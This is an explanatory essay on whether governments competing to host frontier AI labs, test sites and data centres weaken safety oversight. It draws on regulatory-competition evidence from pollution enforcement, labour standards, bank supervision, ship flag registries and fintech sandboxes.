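# Do national bids to host AI development weaken safety oversight?

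## What governments offer AI companies, and how an offer could weaken oversight

Governments now compete to host artificial intelligence (AI) development, much as they have long competed for car plants and bank headquarters. The small group of companies that train the most capable AI models, called frontier labs, need staff, places to try out their products, and compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Hosting them brings jobs, investment and perhaps some say over the technology. Governments try to attract laboratories, tests or data centres with hosting bids, which are offers of tax relief, land, electricity, public contracts, quick permits or convenient rules. Some governments go further and adopt a hub strategy, a lasting policy of making a place the centre of an industry, and they often expect their regulators to help.

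Critics say these bids weaken safety oversight. A government that wants a company to come, or fears that it will leave, has a reason to go easy on it. It could weaken the rules themselves or its supervision, the day-to-day work of checking firms and enforcing the rules. Outsiders find supervision much harder to observe. The charge matters more for AI than for most industries because a badly supervised model can do harm far from the country that hosted its developer. It is difficult to prove because governments also go easy on new industries for other reasons, including ignorance of what the firms are doing.

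### Five current bids

In December 2025 Japan's Cabinet set out to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Under the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), ministries will encourage AI companies to locate in Japan through start-up support and regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, selected firms test products under a regulator's supervision, usually while the regulator temporarily relaxes some rules.

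India will not tax the income that foreign cloud companies earn by serving customers worldwide from data centres in India until 2047, as the government's press office explained in *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026).

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, made his bid in California in July 2026. His *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) invited foreign companies to choose Korea and promised them data centres, a steady supply of chips and "a global AI test bed and production platform". Yoo (2026), in *South Korea secures nearly $1tr in AI partnerships*, added up the initiatives unveiled that weekend, but more than half of the sum is chips that the Korean firm SK Hynix plans to sell to Nvidia, an export order that has little to do with hosting.

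Singapore signed an agreement with OpenAI in May 2026, in which OpenAI promised more than S$300 million and a laboratory that will grow to over 200 staff. The top civil servant at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the policy as "anchoring global frontier companies here" in the ministry's release, *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026).

The most ambitious proposal came from Austria. In June 2026 the United States government cut off foreign access to the best models of Anthropic, another frontier lab. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that Austria responded by urging the European Union to explore hosting the company. The Austrian government published its letter to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner.

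None of these governments explicitly offers to ignore dangerous models. Japan comes closest, with its sandboxes. India attaches conditions to its tax holiday, but they concern corporate form and location: the Indian authorities must approve the company and the data centre, an Indian firm must run the centre, and sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller. Any effect of such a bid on oversight comes later, mostly through how officials act.

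### Laboratories, test sites and compute

A company can put more pressure on its host if it could easily go elsewhere, and how easily it could do so differs greatly among the three things governments offer.

A small laboratory is easy to set up in a new country. The Singapore office that OpenAI promised in May will house engineers who help local organisations use existing models. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* that by October the company had announced a similar laboratory for Dublin, with 200 jobs. Neither laboratory brought OpenAI's model training to its host city. Moving a whole frontier lab, as Austria would like, would be harder because the researchers, the legal seat and the access to compute would all have to move or be replaced. Toma (2026) argues in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that European law cannot make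 up for American compute.

Test sites are even easier to move. A company that wants to test a delivery robot or a diagnostic tool needs permission, some customers and a few staff, so if one city refuses, it can ask another. But a faulty robot can injure people in the city that allowed the test, so the host has a selfish reason to watch closely. That reason is much weaker for a model that people will use all over the world.

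AI companies can most easily choose between countries before they build a data centre. OpenAI paused a British data-centre project in April 2026, and by September its head of countries, the former British chancellor George Osborne, was praising Canada's energy and land, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*. India's press office justifies the length of its tax holiday by the high upfront cost and long lead times of data centres, and a company that has spent billions on a site cannot credibly threaten to move it. The company can still build its next project in another country, though, and move computing work to its other data centres, so the host government may have little control over the model running at the site.

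### Four ways a bid could weaken oversight

The most visible offer is softer rules. Governments engage in regulatory competition when they set or enforce rules with the aim of attracting or keeping firms. They have a motive to do so because firms can practise regulatory arbitrage, placing an activity wherever the rules suit them best. Japan's AI Act, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, aims to make Japan the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI, and the outline lists powers to gather information, investigate, guide and advise. To ease AI development, the Basic Plan adds a review of the consent rules in Japan's privacy law and an early bill to amend that law. The Cabinet gave this job to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the regulator that protects that consent.

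A government can soften enforcement without changing the law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems, and extra duties may apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But for at least a year, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which implements the Act, will generally open no investigations and impose no fines, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US government's International Trade Administration tells exporters that Korea remains attractive partly because of this transition period. This is some evidence that lenient enforcement attracts companies. It is weak evidence that Korea is being lenient in order to attract them, since grace periods are common for new laws and the ministry has used this one to publish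 guidelines and run a help desk. The evidence would be stronger if the ministry extended the period just as a company Korea was courting faced its first fine.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, whether through interest, career or a shared outlook. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect it in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A hosting bid adds a structural reason, the dual mandate, under which one body must both promote an industry and police it. Korea's science ministry has a dual mandate, and its officials may one day have to fine OpenAI. Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea Has Strong Potential to Become an AI Hub* that the ministry's Vice Minister Ryu asked OpenAI to prioritise the Korean data-centre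 project in its global plans.

A government can also come to depend on a company's goodwill, even if its officials are not trying to serve the company's interests. Much testing of frontier models relies on voluntary access, in which a company lets a government body examine its models though no law requires it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, works this way while British ministers make offers to Anthropic. Because a company can withdraw access, a tester who wants to examine next year's model may word this year's findings gently or agree to keep them private, sincerely believing that some access is better than none. This weakening of oversight is very hard to detect from outside, since no rule has changed and no official has set out to help the company.

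### Three ways a bid could strengthen it

Hosting AI companies can also lead to regulatory learning, in which a regulator gains knowledge that improves its rules or supervision. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and model evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. The bid gave officials closer contact with a frontier lab's models than they would otherwise have had, although through another voluntary arrangement. Japan combines its friendliness to AI companies with more capacity for oversight. The Basic Plan roughly doubles the staff of the country's AI Safety Institute, and the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) adds mechanisms for turning the institute's test results into changes in policy and regulation. Staff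 numbers alone do not show learning, but a rule or an inspection that changed because of the institute's findings would.

A government has leverage over a company with offices, staff and expensive equipment in its country because inspectors can visit the sites and courts can seize the property. To make up for the lack of a local presence, Korean law requires a large foreign AI provider with no office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if, for example, a million Koreans use its service on an average day. The leverage from a local presence is strongest over a finished data centre and weakest over a rented office with 200 engineers.

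Some firms may prefer a host with credible rules. Toma writes that critics mocked Europe's AI Act as an obstacle to innovation, but that its legal stability looked like an asset after Washington disrupted Anthropic's business. Companies have reason to value predictability, since a rule that changes with every government is expensive to follow. But a lax rule can be as stable as a strict one, so a firm that wants predictability will not necessarily want scrutiny. Credible rules attract a company only if it benefits from the scrutiny itself because customers trust a model that a respected regulator has checked.

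### A worked example

A simple example shows when competition pushes governments towards lax supervision. Suppose the world has ten countries, and two of them compete for a laboratory that is worth 10 to whichever hosts it. Each can supervise strictly or laxly. Strict supervision by the host prevents all harm, while lax supervision leads to harm of 12, spread equally over all ten countries, so that each bears 1.2. The laboratory goes to the laxer country, or chooses at random if both supervise equally strictly.

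If both governments are strict, each has an even chance of winning the laboratory, which is worth 10, so each can expect 5 on average. If only one is lax, it wins the laboratory but bears 1.2 in harm, for a net 8.8, while the strict government bears the same harm and gains nothing, for −1.2. If both are lax, each has an even chance of winning and bears 1.2 in harm, so each can expect 3.8 on average.

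| Payoff to one bidder | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| It is strict | 5 | −1.2 |
| It is lax | 8.8 | 3.8 |

Each bidding country does better by being lax, whatever its rival does. It gets 8.8 instead of 5 if the rival is strict, and 3.8 instead of −1.2 if the rival is lax. Both therefore choose to be lax and end up with 3.8 each, though both could have had 5 by being strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The eight countries that never bid lose 1.2 each. The world gains 10 from the laboratory and loses 12 to the harm, so it would have been better off without the laboratory.

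This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that oversight affects the laboratory's choice of site. If it doesn't, perhaps because the laboratory cares only about electricity and tax, each country wins half the time whatever it does, and lax oversight only adds half of 1.2 to its expected losses. Strict oversight is then better whatever the rival does, giving 5 against 4.4 if the rival is strict and 4.4 against 3.8 if the rival is lax.

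If the laboratory again prefers lax rules but the host bears all the harm, each country still does better by being strict. Against a strict rival, a lax country wins the laboratory and ends with 10 minus 12, or −2, when being strict would have given it 5. Against a lax rival, it gets −1 on average by being lax and 0 by being strict, since the rival then takes both the laboratory and the damage.

Real cases lie in between, and the result is sensitive to the first assumption. If the laxer country wins only some of the time, a lax bidder facing a strict rival earns 8.8 multiplied by its chance of winning, which exceeds 5 once that chance passes about 57 per cent. Oversight therefore need not be a company's main concern. On these numbers, a modest preference for the laxer country is enough to reward a lax bid, provided that most of the harm falls on other people.

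The example leaves out learning and leverage, and it assumes that governments know exactly how large the harm will be and that the laboratory never lobbies anyone.

### How states and firms play the game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include the companies' own actions in their account, published in an academic article, *AI regulation* (2025), and in an essay for the website ProMarket. Their qualitative model traces a sequence of decisions, first within one country and then among many.

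Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules. If they evade, the regulator steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies can then leave the market. This process has four possible outcomes. The government may not regulate, because it sees little harm, enforcement costs too much or firms have captured the regulator. Companies may comply and adapt their products, which is most likely when evasion costs more than compliance. Some may comply while others evade, if the state lacks the skill or will to close loopholes. Or companies may withdraw, as Google and Meta did from China, and the country keeps its rules but loses the products.

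Many governments also compete for investment, while companies play them off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results. Countries may keep different regimes and accept some arbitrage. They may harmonise their rules by treaty or mutual recognition. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when its rule on chargers led Apple to adopt the same plug worldwide. Or each country may insist on its own regime whatever the consequences, until companies have to build separate products for each. Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to this last result, which they call strategic fragmentation. In their view, governments will assert their independence over matters such as compute and training data, and cooperate selectively elsewhere. Governments therefore face a trade-off, because the more their rules differ, the more companies must either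 shop around among them or pay to comply with each.

The model describes companies withdrawing from a market, which is different from moving a laboratory. The paper does not dwell on this distinction, but it is the most useful part of the model for understanding hosting bids. A country with many customers can regulate a company it does not host by setting conditions on what the company sells there. If the large markets did this, a host with lax rules would gain little from them, because the company would face the same demands wherever it had its offices. This is the version of the worked example in which strict regulation wins. A small country without such a market has fewer ways to influence AI companies, and hosting may be the best of them. Conditions on sales also give incomplete protection, since a model can do harm before anyone sells it.

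The essay also claims that technology companies captured the privacy regulator in Ireland, an actual host, to prevent enforcement of European data-protection law. It asserts this in one sentence and does not argue for it there. Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what "capture" means.

### What counts as capture

*Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, almost every regulator is captured to some degree. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy*, use a narrower definition, under which a policy outcome must run against the public interest and industry must have brought it about by influencing policymakers through some identifiable mechanism. This excludes cases where industry persuades a government to do something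 good for the public, as well as bad policies that officials devised without industry influence.

Under this definition, the two governments in the worked example have not been captured, because they choose lax oversight without any contact from a company. The cause is regulatory competition, which still leaves the public worse off, and a remedy aimed at lobbyists would not address it.

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewers asked how industry was influencing policy, working from a list of mechanisms that had 15 entries in its final version. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems get discussed and how, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings,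 came up in 13. Academic capture, the shaping of research through funding and promotion, came up in ten, and information management, in which companies choose what officials get to know, came up in nine. The list also includes the revolving door between government and industry jobs, and cultural capture, where officials lean towards people who belong to their own circle or whose status they admire. A hub strategy creates more opportunities for several of these mechanisms because it puts officials and executives in the same meetings, working towards the same announcement.

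The paper sorts captured outcomes into the content of rules, their enforcement and the structures of government. It places both regulatory arbitrage and the failed dual mandate in the last group. Most interviewees feared rules that would be too weak or absent. Few talked about enforcement, probably because there was hardly any AI law to enforce at the time, and none thought that companies were then seeking capture through government structures. The one account of lax enforcement that the paper quotes at length gives a cause other than capture. An interviewee from a philanthropic foundation said that enforcers had let violations involving racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook continue for as long as ten years because they did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act.

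The counts show which mechanisms 17 sets of interviewees found important, not how often those mechanisms operate or whether they succeed. Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The list also fits hosting bids imperfectly. A threat to build elsewhere would presumably count as a private threat, a mechanism the study set aside as less relevant to the United States. That mechanism may be the most important one for a small country bidding against its neighbours, and officials can recognise the threat even if the company never states it.

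### Questions for each case

In any contest to host a project, whether a car factory or a cluster of chips, an observer can ask what the host offered and whether the offer included anything its regulators control. A tax holiday and a promise of light supervision may have different effects.

Changes in what supervisors do after an offer are better evidence of its effect on oversight than speeches about friendliness. These include changes in inspections, the length of investigations, the size of fines, the conditions on permits and the publication of unwelcome findings.

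The hardest question is usually whether the same thing would have happened without the bid, because regulators with no hub to build are also slow and short of staff, and often grant grace periods. The best comparisons are with a similar place that did not bid, with the same regulator before the bid, or with that regulator's treatment of local firms that had no plans to leave.

The result may be laxer supervision, regulatory capture, learning, or some mixture, since a regulator can learn a great deal from a company it has treated gently. Establishing capture requires showing how the company's influence produced the harmful decision, and establishing learning requires identifying a rule or practice that improved because of what the regulator saw.

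## Factories, ships and banks: what happened to standards when places competed

Americans were arguing about whether competition for business weakens oversight half a century before anyone bid for an AI laboratory. In the early 1970s, when Congress was passing the first major national environmental laws, a powerful argument for acting nationally was that states inevitably cut corners on pollution to attract business (Graham 1998, *Environmental Protection & the States*). Economists call this a race to the bottom, and the worked example above is a simple version of it.

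Researchers have since tested the theory on pollution, labour rights and banking, where they can follow dozens of governments or thousands of firms over many years.

### Pollution enforcement in American states

Many American pollution laws set national rules and leave much of the inspecting and fining to the states, so a state can go easy on a factory without changing any statute. In a race to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its rivals would relax its enforcement, while one that is already laxer would do nothing because it has the advantage. Evidence that states copy each other is therefore not enough, because states that move towards their rivals whether they are stricter or laxer may pull each other up as often as down.

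Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, looked for the one-sided pattern in surface mining. Woods pooled data across states and years to estimate whether the gap between a state's enforcement and that of competing states in its region affected how strictly the state enforced. States adjusted their enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors, but showed no significant response when their competitors were stricter. This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence covers a single industry, in which companies can choose only among states with deposits to mine.

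Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, ran a broader test of how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste law from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to the states they competed with for investment, sometimes by tightening enforcement and sometimes by loosening it. Konisky thought the results supported a race to the top as much as a race to the bottom.

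The conflict may arise because such models estimate an average response, which could hide a race among a few desperate states. Konisky tested this in a second paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), by checking whether states with small, slow-growing, polluting or easily moved industries responded more. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and its effect was modest. In several tests, the only states that responded were those that should have felt the least pressure.

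The choice of measure may also matter. Konisky describes work by Fredriksson and Millimet, who used manufacturers' pollution-control costs instead of enforcement counts. They found that states reacted to rivals that began with stricter policies and ignored laxer ones, the reverse of Woods's pattern. Enforcement counts are ambiguous, since fines can fall either because inspectors have become more lenient or because firms pollute less.

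In a later joint paper, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of surface-mining and air-pollution enforcement and found the one-sided pattern in both, more strongly for mining under Republican presidents. This paper deserves more weight than either of the earlier studies because it covers a much longer period and because Konisky had previously found no such pattern. It does not overturn his older results for water and hazardous waste.

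### Labour laws and labour practices

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, examined a similar question in 135 countries over 17 years. They used an index of collective labour rights, such as the rights to join a union, bargain and strike, that scores a country's laws separately from its practices (recorded violations of those laws). For each country and year, they averaged the scores of all the other countries, giving larger economies more weight, and estimated whether the country's own score followed that average.

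Labour standards in one country tended to fall when they fell elsewhere. In the working-paper version of Davies and Vadlamannati's *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), which covers 148 developing countries, a one-point drop in every other country's score went with a drop of about 0.41 points at home. A typical fall in the other countries' scores (one standard deviation) lowered a country's own score by 3.8 per cent. The effect was stronger for practices than for laws. Practices followed those of other countries under all three weightings the researchers used, while laws did so under only two. Countries that ratified the main international conventions on union rights had better laws afterwards but worse practices. Davies and Vadlamannati suspect that some governments pass good laws for show and then ignore violations, although they concede that others may be unable to enforce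 them.

Competition was strongest among countries whose standards were already low. In that group, a typical fall in standards elsewhere reduced a country's score for practices by 4.3 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent among countries with higher standards.

The study's main weakness is how it handles time. Labour rights were declining across the sample, so countries hit by the same debt crisis or change in economic thinking would appear to follow each other. Researchers usually guard against this by giving each year its own constant, which absorbs anything that affected every country that year. Davies and Vadlamannati used a straight trend line instead. When they tried yearly constants, the result reversed, and the coefficient for the whole index fell from 0.41 to −5.8.

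They explain that each country is missing from its own comparison average, so within any one year a strict country faces a lower average than a lax one, which alone produces a negative link. That is reasonable, and a coefficient of −5.8 makes little economic sense anyway. They also point out that laws and practices declined along similar paths yet gave different results, which a shared trend would not explain. But the finding still depends on whether a linear trend captures what the countries had in common. The index also leaves out wages and working conditions, and a rise in recorded violations may partly reflect workers becoming more willing to complain.

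### Two examiners for the same bank

The cleanest measurement of lenient supervision comes from American banks. Strict and lenient regulators are normally hard to compare because firms choose between them, so a lenient regulator's banks may fail more often because weak banks sought it out. But state-chartered banks have two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. After a 1994 law, the two took turns examining most of the smaller, sound ones every 12 or 18 months, so which supervisor came depended on the schedule rather than the bank's condition.

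In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Both apply the same rules and rate banks from 1 (best) to 5. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made most of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in ratings of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Ratings seldom change, so the effect on a single bank was modest. At a first federal examination, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about seven in every hundred banks.

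Under federal supervision, the banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower returns, but their lending grew just as fast.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents state regulators, criticised an early draft in a letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012). It objected that state and federal examiners often work together and discuss ratings, so their judgements are not independent. If so, the true gap is probably wider than the measured one, since consultation should bring ratings closer together. CSBS also rejected the assumption that the harsher rating must be the right one. This objection is stronger, because the rotation shows only that the examiners differ, not which of them is right.

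To answer this, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. States with more bank failures had wider gaps between state and federal ratings, and banks with wide gaps were more likely to get into severe trouble later. They acknowledge that this does not prove that leniency caused the failures, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is above zero, since banks have to take some risks. In 2013 they wrote that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but when a journal published *Inconsistent Regulators* in 2014, they wrote only that it "may" do so.

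*Inconsistent Regulators* tested several explanations that bear directly on hosting bids. Local unemployment mattered most. When it was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about half. State examiners apparently went easy on banks to protect local jobs and lending. Examiners with less training and experience were also more lenient. The paper's 2012 draft named regulatory capture as a partial cause, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption or the revolving door, since the states whose examiners most often left for finance jobs were stricter. The revolving-door test is weaker than it looks because the paper also used the rate of these departures as a measure of examiner quality. Good examiners may be both strict and employable, which could hide some leniency among those hoping for a bank job.

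A state worried about local jobs would be lenient with its banks even if no other state wanted them, so this leniency is only partly evidence of competition. Agarwal and colleagues found more new banks in the more lenient states, but they could not tell whether the leniency attracted the banks.

### Do firms go where the rules are lax?

Relaxing rules attracts investment only if firms care about the rules, and pollution control is usually a small part of the cost of running a factory. According to Konisky's review of the literature, early studies found little sign that environmental rules affected where firms invested, but later ones found that investment does respond to how strict the rules are. Davies and Vadlamannati cite mixed research on labour rights, with some studies finding that strong rights deter foreign investors and others disagreeing.

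However, officials can start a race on a mistaken belief. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that governments that wrongly think investors prefer weak labour rights will still weaken those rights. Workers then lose protections, and the country gains no factories in return.

### When a large market pulls standards up

Competition can also raise standards. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers had to meet them to sell there. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere, and other states adopted California's limits. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several.

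According to Bradford, the Brussels effect requires a large market, a regulator able and willing to set strict rules, and a product that is hard to split into separate versions. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. A rule about how a factory or laboratory operates is easier to avoid, because the company can put the factory somewhere else and still sell to Europeans. The Brussels effect on products can therefore coexist with a race to the bottom among hosts over how those products are made.

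Trade can sometimes spread standards to factories as well. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites work by Prakash and Potoski finding that ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how companies manage their environmental impact, spreads to countries whose main export markets already use it. Davies and Vadlamannati mention similar evidence that labour standards spread between pairs of trading partners. In both cases the pressure comes from the buyer's country, with little involvement from the host government.

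### Ships that choose their flag

Shipowners can change regulators at almost no cost by registering their ships in another country. International law gives the country of registration, called the flag state, exclusive authority over a ship at sea, as FleetLeaks' *EU Cracks Down on Russia's Shadow Fleet* (2026) explains. Open registers, such as those of Panama and Liberia, which critics call flags of convenience, accept ships from foreign owners. They earn fees from these ships, but the harm from a badly maintained ship falls mostly on its crew and on the coast where it runs aground.

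Coastal countries responded by inspecting foreign ships in port. Under the Paris MoU agreement, 27 maritime authorities, nearly all of them European, share their inspection records and choose which ships to inspect according to risk. Inspectors can detain a ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban repeat offenders. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025. It also places flags on a White, Grey or Black List according to how often inspectors detained their ships over three years.

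| Flag | List | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Share ending in detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | White | 1,163 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | White | 5,166 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 4.4% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 5.9% |
| Tanzania | Black | 205 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 31.9% |

The three biggest open registers in these records are now on the White List, although Panama's ships are detained more than four times as often as Denmark's. Port inspections give registers a reason to keep a good record, because it helps them attract shipowners. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so expect fewer inspections, only if its flag is on the White List and has been through an international audit.

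The effect of port inspection on safety is harder to establish. The equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific claims that falling casualty rates prove its inspections work, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, but this is a correlation, and better ship design could also have reduced casualties. In the Paris MoU's own region, the detention rate has risen for two years running, to 4.18 per cent, well above its pre-pandemic level.

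Inspectors also cannot reach a ship that never calls at one of their ports. Russia moves much of its oil in old, uninsured tankers that sail past European coasts without stopping. Some ships falsely claim a country's flag. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, reports that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has counted 587 ships doing this.

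A false flag leaves a ship without a country to protect it, which gives European navies a legal reason to board. They and other authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026. The number of Russia-linked tankers under false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026). But more of the sanctioned tankers have since moved to the Russian register, because closing off the lenient flags drove some owners to a government with its own reasons to protect them.

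For AI, the closest thing to port inspection would be requiring safety tests before a model can be sold in a market. The tests would miss models never sold there, just as port inspection misses ships that never dock.

### Statutes or enforcement?

Most of this evidence is about enforcement, partly because federal law fixed the rules in the mining, pollution and banking studies, so only enforcement could vary much from state to state. Of the four main studies, only Davies and Vadlamannati's compared laws with practices directly. They found that practices weaken more readily than laws, which is plausible because a government can neglect inspections without a vote or press coverage, but their study has the most fragile statistics.

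Legislatures sometimes weaken oversight openly. Many American states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to limit pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. In AI, where many governments have few binding rules to enforce, competition could also discourage governments from drafting laws, and a study of enforcement records would miss that effect.

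### Very large firms

Statistical studies need many similar firms. In 1996 the average bank in the rotation study had assets of about $95 million if its federal examiner was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and about $160 million if it was the Federal Reserve. State examiners' leniency relative to federal examiners was about 30 per cent greater for a bank one standard deviation larger. Agarwal and colleagues could not separate the possible reasons: larger banks pay higher fees to the state, employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change regulators. All of these would apply to a frontier lab, but the data do not show whether the pattern continues at that scale.

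The experience of the largest American banks suggests that national bids to host AI development might weaken safety oversight. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched federal regulators in 2007 after its existing ones had begun to question its property appraisals and riskier loans. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) complained that regulators never took formal enforcement action against the largest banks that taxpayers later rescued, and never classed any of them as a problem bank. CSBS was defending its own members, who supervise smaller banks, but its point about which banks escaped scrutiny is fair.

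There are so few frontier labs that researchers cannot calculate a useful average and often have no similar firm for comparison. If a regulator closes an investigation into one lab, outsiders cannot look at a hundred other cases to check whether it had good reasons. Konisky borrows a more practical test from the political scientist Kathryn Harrison, based on whether the firm's threat to leave is credible, how much its departure would hurt, and what politicians would lose by giving way. Konisky's evidence for the second condition was modest and based on the size of a state's economy, not on how much the state depended on any one company.

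## Fintech sandboxes: Britain's 2016 scheme and its copies

In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, opened a regulatory sandbox to financial technology (fintech) companies. These companies offer such things as payment apps, automated investment advice and cryptocurrency trading. Of the firms that applied in 2025 to the sandbox or to the advice service that runs beside it, 87 per cent were start-ups with fewer than ten staff, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights* (2026). Hardly any firm in the sandbox could put pressure on the government or the FCA by threatening to leave, as a firm like Countrywide could. Any leniency in the FCA's supervision therefore probably has another source, such as a wish to see the industry grow.

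The FCA expected its sandbox to draw entrepreneurs and investors to Britain. It was responding in part to concern in Treasury reports that fintech firms struggled to raise money.

### From application to exit

A British financial firm normally needs every relevant authorisation before it serves its first customer, and to get one it must state exactly how its product will work. Start-ups prefer to release a rough version, watch how people use it and change it. Few would pay for full authorisation to run a trial with ten customers, so the FCA designed the sandbox for such trials.

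A firm applies with a test plan that includes how it will judge success. At first the FCA took applications in two rounds a year. It accepted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019 (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, 2020). Firms can now apply at any time.

The FCA then chooses among the applicants, looking for firms that need its help and have a new product that benefits British consumers and improves on what they can already buy. It also wants a well-developed test plan and ways to protect and compensate customers. About 95 firms applied in 2025, and the FCA accepted 13 per cent, or about a dozen. It often rejects payment and credit products that have become ordinary, and proposals that are vague about how consumers would benefit.

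Each accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps it design the test and complete the paperwork for a restricted authorisation. They also agree on safeguards, such as a cap on the number of customers. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules, but it cannot exempt anyone from an Act of Parliament. It says its standards are the same inside and outside the sandbox, and that only the effort needed to meet them varies, since a firm with 50 customers poses less risk than one with 5,000.

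Next, the firm runs a live test, selling to real customers for about six months and reporting regularly to the FCA. Afterwards it writes a final report and leaves the sandbox. Many firms then apply for permanent authorisation. Others agree with the FCA that they don't need it, or rethink the business.

Firms in the sandbox escaped less regulation than many had hoped, according to Fahy's Utrecht University thesis, *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation*. The thesis draws on everything the FCA had published about the scheme, a survey of 32 firms, and interviews with 21 fintech firms, 15 of which had been through the sandbox. Some founders had taken the FCA's phrase "safe space" literally and expected to test without any authorisation. Several found the sandbox no quicker or easier than the ordinary route. In the survey, a third of firms wanted to join to make sure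 they were complying with the law, twice as many as wanted a cheaper or faster authorisation. The FCA mostly offered its staff's time, with modest relief from the rules.

### Why more than 50 countries copied it

Sandboxes spread faster than anyone could evaluate them. By 2019, barely two years after the first British firms left theirs, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions were running or planning one, according to *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019). The FinTech Working Group of the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for Inclusive Finance (UNSGSA) produced the report with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), whose researchers interviewed 40 regulators.

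Sandboxes are attractive because firms get to market sooner, consumers get more choice, officials learn about new products, and the country can advertise itself as friendly to innovation. They also looked cheap to run. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, quotes the legal scholar Ross Buckley and colleagues, who attribute the popularity of sandboxes to the hope of encouraging innovation without committing many staff.

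Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for the UN and Cambridge report had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. One developing country spent 18 months designing its sandbox, including about six days each from 10 to 15 senior managers. One regulator in a rich country had ten full-time staff on its sandbox, while another had one person and achieved correspondingly little. The report estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that about a quarter of regulators launched a sandbox without first checking whether it was feasible or whether any firm wanted it. It suggests that some did so to keep up with other countries.

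Countries that open sandboxes are engaged in regulatory competition, using the sandbox as a signal to fintech firms. Like the bidders in the worked example, each country has a reason to join in, but as Allen points out, the signal is worth less with every new sandbox. The benefit to Britain is hard to see in the funding totals. Its share of the world's fintech funding rose from under 15 per cent in 2010–2014 to over 20 per cent in 2015–2019, but the sandbox can explain very little of that rise, because it admitted 118 firms, most of them tiny, and none before the end of 2016.

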